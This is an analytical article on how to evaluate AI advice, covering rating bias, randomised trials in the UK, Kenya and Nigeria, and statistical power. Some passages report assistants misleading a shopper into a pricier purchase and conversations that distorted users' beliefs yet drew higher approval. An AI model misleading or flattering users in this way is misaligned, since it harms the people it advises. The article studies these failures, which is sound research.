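Unlike immediate ratings, ratings given after the result is known are also subject to outcome bias. Of every 100 people who take course A on the assistant's correct advice, 30 will fail, and many of them will rate the advice badly because they failed. A single late rating is therefore a poor measure of whether a piece of advice was correct, but averages are more useful. If everyone who passes gives a thumbs-up and everyone who fails gives a thumbs-down, course A gets 70% approval and course B gets 50%. The better recommendation gets the higher average as long as similar people take each course.

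Users also rate the outcome they got without knowing whether another option would have been better. In one of Liang and colleagues' examples, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks at the lowest price. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The assistant trained on simulated outcomes said that only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The customer would learn that the racks were adjustable and have no reason to complain, although the purchase scores only 770 / 950, or 0.81. Liang and colleagues could fix this in the simulation by showing the customer the facts about every option, which real users rarely get.

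Some users don't notice even when the outcome is bad. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of the assistant Claude had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

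Approval was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words and regretted it, for example after sending a partner a message the assistant had written. But approval was above average when users had adopted a false belief. Some of these users had moved house or ended relationships because of these beliefs, and most still held them.

These ratings come only from users who chose to give one, and each applies to a whole conversation. Approval was also low among users with regrets partly because the software identified many of those conversations by their expressions of regret. Even so, the contrast fits the results from the shop, where ratings fell only once customers learned that the product lacked the feature.

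The bias may not pass directly into the next model, because developers often train assistants with a preference model, which scores replies by what people are likely to prefer and by the developer's own standards. Sharma and colleagues used one to select the best of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, all designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgement. This selection had little effect on the share of replies that took over the user's judgement. The preference model was less biased than the raw ratings would suggest, but it didn't correct the problem.

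### What ratings measure well

Users are the best judges of several things that affect whether advice is useful to them: whether they understood the reply, whether it answered their question, whether they have the money and time for the plan, and whether they intend to act on it.

A single satisfaction score mixes the advice's fit, the user's understanding of it and their willingness to act on it with their prediction of whether it will work and the pleasure of hearing agreement. Evaluators will learn more from narrow questions. "Is there anything here you couldn't do?" tests whether the advice fits the user, and "What will you do first?" tests whether they understood it and are willing to act. If several users name a first step that the assistant never recommended, the reply was unclear, even if they rated it highly.

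How well an early rating predicts the result also depends on how the assistant was trained. In Liang and colleagues' study with people, users of the assistant trained on simulated outcomes tended to give higher immediate ratings when their purchases were better. For the assistant trained on immediate ratings, those ratings were not significantly correlated with the quality of the purchase.

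## Randomised trials of advice in everyday life

A randomised trial can estimate how a group of people would have fared without the advice, which user ratings cannot do. Such trials come closest to showing whether advice helps people reach their goals. Their results need careful interpretation, though, because researchers control only who is offered advice.

### The effect of an offer

Researchers can't make participants follow advice. Leaving out the people who ignored it would make the comparison unfair, because those who act on advice may be more motivated or have more time. Researchers therefore compare everyone who was offered the advice with everyone who wasn't. The difference between the groups depends on how good the advice is, how many people act differently because of it, and how well they carry it out. Even excellent advice will have no effect if nobody acts on it or if everyone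 would have done the same thing without it.

Suppose an assistant advises job seekers to contact employers directly instead of waiting for advertisements. Researchers offer the advice to 1,000 of 2,000 people, chosen by chance, and find the following:

| | Offer | No offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted employers directly | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Had a job after three months | 46% | 40% | 6 points |

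The offer raised employment by 6 points. To find out what contacting employers did for the people who did it only because of the advice, divide one difference by the other:

effect on those who follow only because advised = difference in results / difference in following rates

Because chance formed the groups, both contain about the same mix of people. Some 20% would contact employers anyway, and 40% won't do it even with the advice. The offer changes nothing for these people, so the six extra jobs per 100 people must all have gone to the remaining 40. Their employment rate therefore rose by 6 / 40, or 15 percentage points.

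The calculation fails if the offer also helps in some other way. If the conversation prompts people to improve their CVs, and better CVs alone produce two of the six extra jobs, the effect of contacting employers is only 4 / 40, or 10 points. The calculation also fails if the advice puts some people off an action they would otherwise have taken, or if people in one group affect those in the other. For example, an advised job seeker might take a job that an unadvised one would have got, which makes the advice look better than it is. Even when the assumptions hold, the 15 points apply only to people whose behaviour the advice changed.

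An effect is also harder to detect when few people follow the advice. The trial of exam courses A and B needed about 90 people per course. If everyone without advice takes B, and only half of those advised to take A do, the two groups' pass rates become 60% and 50%, and the trial needs nearly 400 people per group. This is one reason such trials can be very large. In *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment*, Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues studied 212,277 people in France and encouraged a random 56.3% of them to use an automated job-search coach.

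In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a trial at a large public hospital in China that gave randomly chosen patients access to a chatbot before their appointments. The trial covered more than 10,000 visits, but only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot. Access lowered the share of patients who received a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. Dividing by 0.17 gives a drop of 27 points among those who used the chatbot. By the same calculation, using it raised the share who had diagnostic tests by 16 points.

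These changes match the chatbot's advice. It attached cautions to 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. The effects were concentrated among physicians who said they were open to patients' views, so the result of the advice depended on the physician, who had never seen it. To check whether the trial had affected patients without access, the researchers compared those whose physician also saw patients with access to those whose physician did not, and found no difference.

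These results don't show that the advice was correct, because a patient's goal is to get well, not to leave without a prescription. Chen and colleagues don't establish how many of the prescriptions patients didn't receive were unnecessary, or whether patients were better off. Patients with access were slightly less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but the evidence is weak, and some may have stayed away for reasons other than better health.

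### Personal advice in the UK

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, tested AI advice on ordinary personal problems. For *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people broadly representative of the UK population. Each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic and answered questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o.

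Eight groups discussed a personal problem with the model, and a ninth talked about a hobby or interest. For the first eight, the researchers tested every combination of three optional parts of the model's instructions: an emphasis on safety, a request for concrete steps, and the participant's personal details. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later to report whether they had followed the advice and how they were doing.

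In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions. Personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, and the other two instructions made no clear difference. People were not noticeably more cautious when the advice had larger consequences, and 62% of those who described their problem as very severe still reported following it.

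A high following rate doesn't mean the advice changed much. An assistant that recommends what the user already plans to do could have a following rate near 100% and no effect. Participants may also misremember what they did or give the answers they think the researchers want.

People may find advice convincing without acting differently, which is another reason for caution. In an experiment with real money, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Participants found the AI's advice far more convincing than the human advice. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without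 advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The AI had affirmed the user's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, so it had little to change. How much to give away is a question about goals more than means, but the same could happen with advice about means.

Companies and charities sometimes cite the share of people who follow their advice as proof that it works. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026) cites a survey in which 70% of farmers said they had applied recommendations from its assistant, FarmerChat, within 30 days. Without a comparison group, this figure doesn't show what the farmers would have done without the assistant. It also doesn't show whether their harvests improved.

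### Checking the advice for harm

The UK researchers also had to protect participants from dangerous advice, so they built an automated grader that checked each of GPT-4o's messages before the participant saw it. Clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors wrote rubrics and rated thousands of sample replies from 0 (not harmful) to 4 (severely harmful). The researchers trained a small Llama model on these ratings.

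The trained grader distinguished safe replies from harmful ones with 96% accuracy, but that test was easier than the real task because it left out replies at level 2, in the middle of the scale. When the grader had to identify the exact level of harm, its accuracy was 70%. The experts agreed poorly, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.35 depending on the field. Luettgau and colleagues disregarded the ratings of the least consistent experts and removed replies on which the remaining ratings differed widely, so the grader was trained and tested on the clearer cases.

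During the trial, the system replaced any message that the grader flagged. The researchers later read only the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o wrote was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. These figures exclude any harmful advice that the grader missed. They also don't measure whether the harmless advice was useful. For example, telling someone to believe in themselves is safe, but it may not help them get the promotion they want.

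### Why followers felt better

Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being by combining questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep, physical symptoms, work and social life into a single score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored 0.09 points lower than those who had discussed a hobby. By the follow-up the gap had narrowed to 0.02 points, and the data were consistent with anything from 0.07 points lower to 0.04 points higher. The share of people whose depression or anxiety became clearly worse was similar in every group, at roughly 6–8%.

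Well-being rose more among people who said they had followed the advice than among those who hadn't, by 0.11 points in the advice groups and 0.17 in the hobby group. In both groups, those who said they had followed it also answered about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether the advice had made them feel better.

A difference in improvement between people who followed the advice and people who didn't does not show that following it helped, because nobody assigned people to follow it. Suppose that half of 100 people are determined to change something in their lives. The determined ones improve by two points on some scale, the others don't improve, and the advice has no effect on anyone. If 90% of the determined people and 60% of the others follow the advice, it will look helpful, because the 75 followers improve by 1.2 points on average and the 25 non-followers by 0.4.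 Someone who likes to give encouraging answers might also report both following the advice and feeling better.

The trial doesn't show that following the advice was useless either. Suppose that acting on a suggestion from either kind of conversation raised well-being by 0.11 points. The advice groups followed suggestions 16 percentage points more often than the hobby group, so their average well-being would be higher by 0.16 × 0.11, or about 0.02 points, which is too small for the trial to distinguish from zero. The formula for people who follow only because advised can't solve this problem, because "following" meant different actions in the advice and hobby groups.

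The trial shows that a single conversation with GPT-4o about a personal problem did little or nothing more for well-being than one about hobbies. Every participant talked to the model, so the trial can't show how either conversation compares with having no conversation.

### Whether well-being is the right yardstick

The participants had different goals, and general well-being is an imprecise measure of whether they reached them. Someone who asks how to change careers may follow excellent advice and spend the next three weeks anxious about interviews. Someone who wants to leave an unhappy relationship may feel worse for months after leaving. In both cases, the advice could be correct even if the person's well-being score was low at three weeks.

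An average also hides successes that matter to a few people. If the advice solved the problem of one participant in five, and each of them gained 0.2 points of well-being, the average would rise by 0.04 points, an increase the UK results do not rule out. Still, general well-being is a sensible measure for someone whose goal is to feel better, and it can reveal harm to people who reach a narrower goal by giving up too much.

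A better test records each person's goal before the advice and measures progress towards it. Baier (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Career Guidance in Kenya*, plans to do this for job seekers. Participants will state beforehand what they value in a job. Six to nine months later, the trial will measure their employment and earnings and score the job they hold by those preferences. An assistant that steers everyone towards the best-paid work would score lower on this measure if some participants wanted regular hours.

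A trial with narrow goals and a long follow-up can detect effects that a general questionnaire would probably miss. *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* describes a field experiment in which job seekers received messages suggesting other suitable occupations and comparing their prospects. Among unemployed people in the weakest job markets, employment, working hours and income all rose by 5–6% after 18 months. The messages did not come from a chatbot, but researchers could test similar recommendations from an AI assistant in the same way.

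Trials of AI advisers often measure something easier to measure than whether people reached their goals. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a model about relationships every day for five days. The study measured how close people felt to the AI and whether they regretted what they had told it, among other things, but not whether their relationships improved. Ebner, Hofer and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI into career coaching*, found that a coaching chatbot reduced negative feelings over three weeks in a trial with 82 people. That is a benefit, but it doesn't show that anyone's career improved.

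### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could help 640 small-business owners in Kenya earn more. They gave 322 randomly chosen owners a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp and sent links to business training guides to the other 318. The guides served as a placebo because earlier research suggested they would have almost no effect.

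The owners reported their profits and revenue in three surveys before the trial and four during the two months or so after it began. The researchers combined weekly and monthly figures into one index, and 97% of the owners completed every survey. Of the 322 with access, 275 used the assistant at least once. The researchers compared the whole sample and then, as planned in advance, the halves that had performed worse and better before the trial:

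| Owners | Effect of access on business performance | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | None detected | 0.32 |
| Initially weaker half | Nearly 10% worse | 0.02 |
| Initially stronger half | Perhaps over 15% better | 0.09 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the assistant had no effect, corrected here for the number of comparisons. The loss in the weaker half is thus better established than the gain in the stronger half. The difference between the halves had a corrected p-value of 0.02. The researchers had also planned to compare men with women and frequent ChatGPT users with others, but found no clear difference in either comparison.

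Many owners in the placebo group may also have been using AI. Otis and colleagues list 38% of that group as using ChatGPT at least once a week, but their later article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, states that 80% of the participants had never used any generative AI tool. These figures are hard to reconcile. If the higher rate of use is right, the trial tested what a tailored assistant and regular reminders added for many people who already had AI advice.

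### The same advice, different choices

In their 2024 working paper, Otis and colleagues found little sign that the weaker owners asked worse questions or received worse advice. 88% of the weaker owners and 84% of the stronger ones asked at least one question, and the two halves asked about similar topics. A statistical model used to tell the halves apart by their questions was right 49.2% of the time, no better than guessing, and it did no better with the assistant's replies. The test was too small to rule out subtle differences, but the two halves don't seem to have received very different advice.

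What they did with the advice differed more. The owners described recent changes to their businesses, and the researchers searched these descriptions for particular words:

| | Weaker half | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned discounts or advertising, placebo group | 41.0% | 54.7% |
| Change with access to the assistant | +11.9 points | −4.5 points |
| Increase in mentions of the assistant itself | +1.8 points | +10.3 points |

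The weaker owners used discounts and advertising more often when they had the assistant. The drop in the stronger half could be chance. Stronger owners with the assistant also used more unusual words, which suggests they made changes specific to their own businesses. One internet café owner began renting out gaming accessories, and a car-wash owner introduced a new detergent and sold cold drinks to waiting customers.

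Otis and colleagues conclude that the stronger owners were better at choosing from a mixed set of suggestions. This is plausible, but the trial didn't randomise which suggestions owners chose. The table also shows that stronger owners in the placebo group mentioned discounts or advertising about as often as weaker owners with the assistant did, so the explanation can't simply be that these tactics are bad for every business.

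The profit margin could explain why the same tactic helps one shop and hurts another. A shop that buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100 makes 20. A 10% discount cuts that to 10, so the shop must sell twice as many to earn the same profit. If the shop buys the item for 40 shillings, the discount cuts the profit from 60 to 50, and selling 20% more is enough. An adviser needs to know the margin before it can recommend a discount.

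Otis and colleagues reproduce one conversation that shows how this can go wrong. A milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices because the supplier had, and was losing customers. The assistant had been instructed to learn about the business first, but it immediately offered five strategies, including bulk discounts. When the seller asked for more on pricing, the assistant's suggestions included "buy one get one free", though it hadn't asked what the milk cost. The seller later tried yoghurt, another of the assistant's ideas, and reported that it hadn't worked.

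By contrast, the owner of a fast-food business from the stronger half objected when the assistant suggested unusual dishes, saying they would cost more to make and drive away customers with low incomes. The assistant then proposed cheap local ingredients and smaller portions. Two conversations aren't enough to show why the halves differed, but the second owner supplied the kind of fact that the assistant had failed to ask for.

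### When users can't filter the advice

The evidence standard is clear about whether a single suggestion to one of the weaker owners was incorrect. Recommending "buy one get one free" to a seller with a thin margin is incorrect if asking about costs would have shown that the offer would probably lose money, even if another seller could profit from it.

A list of suggestions is harder to judge because it leaves the final choice to the user. One way is to weight the effect of each suggestion by the chance that this user will act on it:

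value of the list to a user = Σ q(i) × v(i)

Here q(i) is the chance that the user acts on suggestion *i*, and v(i) is what acting on it would do for the user's goal. Suppose two café owners receive the same three suggestions and each acts on one:

| Suggestion | Effect on profit | Chance that a skilled owner chooses it | Chance that a struggling owner chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent out gaming accessories | +15% | 80% | 20% |
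| Advertise more | −5% | 10% | 30% |
| Cut prices | −10% | 10% | 50% |
| Expected effect of the list | | +10.5% | −3.5% |

The list helps the skilled owner, but the struggling owner would do better without it, and better still with only the first suggestion. An expert grading the text would give both replies the same mark. As in the Professor Procrastinate case, an adviser who wants the user to succeed has to consider what the user will actually do.

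The assistant couldn't tell from the owners' questions which kind of owner it was talking to, as the statistical model's failure shows. But it could have asked about their profits and revenue, which the researchers had used to divide the owners. An assistant that doesn't ask can still rank its suggestions and state the condition under which each one works.

The researchers had also warned owners that the advice might be wrong and told them to think carefully about what to use, yet the weaker half still did worse. Such a warning may affect who is to blame for a loss, but it doesn't make a bad suggestion more useful for reaching the user's goal.

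The more serious objection is that protecting people who choose badly could take useful ideas away from others. If the assistant had offered only cautious, familiar steps, the stronger owners might have lost the ideas that helped them. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, the researchers suggest giving the assistant more data about the business, or adding checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy margins. The Kenyan trial didn't test any of these, but they are worth testing because they could help weaker owners choose better without hiding good ideas from everyone else.

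An evaluator should report effects for different kinds of user as well as the average, and should name the groups before seeing the results. Someone who tries 20 unrelated ways of dividing the participants, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, will on average find one false difference even if the advice affects everyone equally.

### Trials with newer models

A newer assistant than GPT-4 might ask the milk seller about costs without being told to, but few trials have yet reported results that could show whether its users would earn more. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial in which entrepreneurs in Kampala use a language model as a mentor and report their business performance over several surveys. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) describes a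 plan to compare spoken AI advice with structured training in Tanzania after six months.

Farming has a longer record of such trials. According to Devex's *Customized digital advice can help farmers adapt and thrive*, more than 15 randomised trials in eight countries have tested digital advice such as text messages and videos. Crop yields improved overall, although some early services had little effect. Researchers have now registered trials of AI advisers that will measure farmers' results directly:

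- *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 villages in Kenya and will measure yields and household income for users of FarmerChat.
- *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers 317 villages, with FarmerChat available to the advised farmers until the end of 2027.
- *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 villages in Nigeria and will measure spending on fertiliser, yields and profit margins.

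All three trials randomly assign whole villages rather than individual farmers. This makes advised farmers less likely to pass the recommendations on to neighbours in the comparison group, which would make the advice look less effective than it is.

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared the personal finance advice of a newer model, GPT-5.2, with the economic theory of lifetime saving. It found that following the advice would move people towards what the theory recommends. They would hold larger savings buffers, more of them would invest in diversified share funds, and they would hold a smaller proportion of shares as they aged. Unlike in Kenya, the advice differed between users. About two-thirds of the gap between the shareholdings recommended to men and to women came from differences in what they wrote, and one-third from the gender label alone. The comparison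 can show whether the advice agrees with the theory, but a trial of whether young savers reach retirement with enough money would take decades.

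## Studies that judged the same advice in several ways

When two studies of AI advice disagree, they have usually tested different assistants on different people, so it is hard to tell whether the method of judging caused the disagreement. Researchers can find out by applying several methods to the same advice. Two groups have done this in primary care, one in Nigeria and the other in Kenya. In both studies, a language model advised health workers, who then decided what to do for the patient.

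### Two plans for every patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 visits to two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. Each patient first saw a community health worker with a three-year diploma. The worker wrote a care plan with the likely diagnosis, the tests to order and the treatment to give depending on the test results. The clinic's software sent these notes to a language model instructed to reply like a supervising physician. After reading the reply, the worker wrote a revised plan.

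For ethical reasons, nobody carried out either plan. The patient then saw a physician at the same clinic, repeated their story, and received that physician's treatment. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with matching symptoms, even if the physician hadn't ordered any. After the results came back, the physician rated the worker's two plans, labelled A and B in random order.

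Since every patient had both an original and a revised plan, differences between patients can't explain differences between the two plans. But a worker who reread the original plan without the model's advice might also have improved it, so the design does not separate the effect of the advice from the effect of rereading.

The researchers used four yardsticks, and they also asked the workers what they thought of the advice:

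| Yardstick | What it rests on | Verdict on the revised plans |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers' opinion | Their own use of the advice | Better care in 95% of visits |
| On-site physicians' ratings | An examination of the same patient | Little or no improvement |
| Similarity to the physician's plan | A comparison of diagnoses and prescriptions | Almost no change |
| Laboratory tests | Results for three conditions | Mixed |
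| Academic physicians' ratings | The written records of 59 patients | Clear improvement |

The workers took the advice seriously, changing the prescriptions in 54% of plans, the diagnoses in 41% and the tests in 33%. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but in a survey at the end of their time in the study, 56% agreed that its advice had contained errors. Workers had to explain in writing any error they reported during a visit, which probably reduced the number of reports.

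### What the on-site physicians saw

Because of a software fault, the physicians always read the original plan first during the first few weeks. Abaluck and colleagues therefore used physicians' ratings only from the 491 visits after 25 February, 450 of which had complete ratings.

The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, counting small ones such as not telling the patient to rest. The share was 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The revised plans were slightly less likely to omit a needed medicine (down 2.5 points from 38%) or care instructions (down 2.2 points from 41%). But the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The most harmful errors may have become about one point less common, though this could be due to chance.

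The physicians don't seem to have marked the revised plans down because they disliked AI. The blinding wasn't perfect, since they correctly guessed which plan had AI help 58% of the time. But they gave better ratings to the plans they believed were AI-assisted, and the results barely changed when the researchers accounted for these guesses.

For *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2025) named four main outcomes in advance, in January 2025: any treatment error, severe treatment errors, which plan was better, and whether treatment fitted the test results. None clearly improved. Apart from the workers' own verdict, only the academic physicians' ratings were favourable, and those were a secondary outcome.

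### Why the academic physicians disagreed

Three academic physicians from Kano with postgraduate training in family medicine took part, and two of them reviewed each case. They read the on-site physician's notes and all the test results, then rated the worker's two plans without knowing which was which. The 59 cases were not typical. Abaluck and colleagues chose patients whose original plan the on-site physician had considered very harmful, or whose two plans had received very different ratings. The fair comparison is therefore with the on-site physicians' ratings of the same 59 patients:

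| Effect of AI advice, in percentage points | Academic physicians | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Plans with any error | −15.8 | −3.6 |
| Plans that could cause short-term harm | −12.5 | −5.0 |
| Plans that could cause long-term harm | −8.4 | −6.5 |
| Plans judged the less harmful of the two | +25.4 | −7.1 |

The on-site physicians' figures could all be due to chance, since each rests on one rating per plan. The two groups' estimates of long-term harm are close, and the academic physicians' result is more certain partly because they gave twice as many ratings. The two groups do seem to disagree about which plan was less harmful, where their figures differ by more than 30 points.

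Abaluck and colleagues read the cases and concluded that patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure accounted for much of the disagreement. They print a sample reply about a patient with a sore leg and a blood pressure of 163/107. The model's advice to the worker was to measure the pressure again and treat it before prescribing naproxen, a painkiller that can raise it further. The academic physicians expected more benefit from such changes than the on-site physicians did.

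The academic physicians may be right, since they had more training and may know more about the long-term risks. Or the on-site physicians, who had met the patients, may have doubted that they would keep taking the tablets. The two groups may also have had different goals in mind. Treating high blood pressure does little for a patient who only wants relief from a sore leg, but it matters a great deal to one who also wants to avoid a stroke. The clinic had instructed the model to treat high blood pressure as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. When reviewers rate "harm" on a form that doesn't name the goal, each of them has to choose one.

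One further result suggests that judges working from written records don't always favour AI-assisted plans. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the harm in the 450 cases, and its ratings also showed no clear difference between the original and revised plans. However, GPT-5 rated 96% of the original plans as potentially harmful in the short term, compared with 52% for the physicians, so its ratings had little room to show an improvement.

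### What the laboratory tests showed

Laboratory results don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. The table counts patients as free of a condition if they tested negative or had no matching symptoms, and leaves out those with a missing result:

| | Malaria | Urinary infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who had the condition | 15 | 15 | 49 |
| Tested under the original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
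| Tested under the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested by the physician | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition tested under the original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Patients without the condition tested under the revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Patients without the condition tested by the physician | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The advice cut some unnecessary malaria testing, which was sensible in the dry season, when malaria is rare. It also led workers to order more tests for the other two conditions, almost all on patients who didn't have them. Workers added 27 anaemia tests and one came back positive. That is 3.7%, while 11% of the adults in the sample had anaemia, so picking adults at random might have done better. (With a single positive result, this could easily be bad luck.)

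In the one malaria case that dropped out, good advice led to a bad decision. The model's advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment. The worker instead deleted the test and kept the malaria drug.

The tests are a limited measure of the advice. For malaria, the original plans already covered 13 of the 15 cases, so the advice could add at most two. The clinics also treated conditions other than these three, such as ulcers and ear infections. For patients with those conditions, the table counts only the tests they didn't need.

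The table also gives reason to doubt the physicians as a standard. Before seeing the extra results, they ordered tests for 16 of the 79 cases, while the health workers' original plans would have covered 19. This is a bigger problem for the comparison between plans, which used the physician's plan from before the results arrived, than for the physicians' ratings, which they gave after seeing the results. In that comparison, a worker who correctly suspected anaemia when the physician didn't would have counted as departing from the standard.

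### Which recommendations the workers followed

Even if much of the advice was poor, the workers could have benefited by choosing the good parts. To check this, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 list the model's recommendations, judge whether each would bring the plan closer to the physician's, and record whether the worker followed it:

| Effect on the plan | Recommendations per patient | Followed | Following rate |
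|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |
| All | 3.76 | 1.27 | 34% |

Of the recommendations the workers followed, 58% brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with the 53% expected if they had chosen at random. They were best at filtering general advice to patients, where they followed 34% of the recommendations that agreed with the physician and 11% of those that didn't. They hardly distinguished between the two kinds of recommendation for tests, where the rates were 48% and 45%.

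These figures depend on an automated grader and on the assumption that the physician's plan was correct, which the malaria and anaemia results give some reason to doubt. They still fit the other findings. For every ten patients, workers adopted about seven recommendations that moved the plan towards the physician's and four that moved it away. The net gain of about three is small compared with the number of differences between the two plans, and some of it came from recommendations about questions to ask or things to write down, which would not change the treatment.

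### Penda Health's first study

The evidence from Kenya comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and work without a physician in the room. Penda built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the clinician's notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red mark before continuing.

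*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult, which Penda had randomly given to half the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about 5.5 fewer per 100 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about 7 fewer per 100 visits) in the visits with AI Consult.

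The reviewers often disagreed about whether a record contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement doesn't favour either group and usually makes a real difference look smaller. The more serious worry is that the tool affected the records as well as the care. By the end of the study, the typical clinical note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

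### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used patients' results as their main measure. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who didn't know which officers had AI Consult phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event, also without knowing which officers had AI Consult.

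The panel's physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The physicians were rating written records, but the research centre NIHR Birmingham BRC presented the ratings as proof of better decisions in the title of its announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

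Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the trial's main analysis gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failures were rare, the odds ratio is close to a ratio of risks, so 0.77 means roughly 23% fewer failures with the tool.

The likeliest reason is that the two groups used different clinics. Chance had assigned the clinicians, but there were only a few at each clinic and some saw far more patients than others. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients with AI Consult and 9% of those without it, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. An invented example with two clinics shows what this can do:

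| | Clinic with sicker patients | Clinic with healthier patients | Both clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 16 of 2,000 (0.8%) | 112 of 5,000 (2.2%) |
| Without the tool | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 35 of 3,500 (1.0%) | 95 of 5,000 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics. It looks worse overall only because more of its patients come from the clinic where treatment fails more often. Agweyu and colleagues' analysis in effect compares patients within clinics. It also allows for differences between clinicians, so one clinician with many failures doesn't dominate a group.

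So the adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a 45% decrease in the odds to an 8% increase, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

### How many patients a rare outcome needs

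The interval is wide largely because Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, though few tools halve the number of failures. They attribute the width partly to a lower failure rate than they had expected, but the rate without the tool was 2.0%, exactly what they had assumed.

The formula used earlier for the licensing exam shows how quickly the numbers grow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial needs

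n = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / 0.005²

or about 10,800 patients per group. This assumes that each patient is independent of the others. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so an extra patient from a clinician already in the trial adds less information than one from a new clinician. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying the number of patients by 1.5. The same allowance here gives about 16,200 per group, more than three times what the trial had. If AI Consult really reduced failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial of the actual size would have had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

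### Explanations for the disagreement

Because there were so few failures, the Kenyan results are compatible with a real improvement in care, but they don't show one. Several other things could explain the better ratings.

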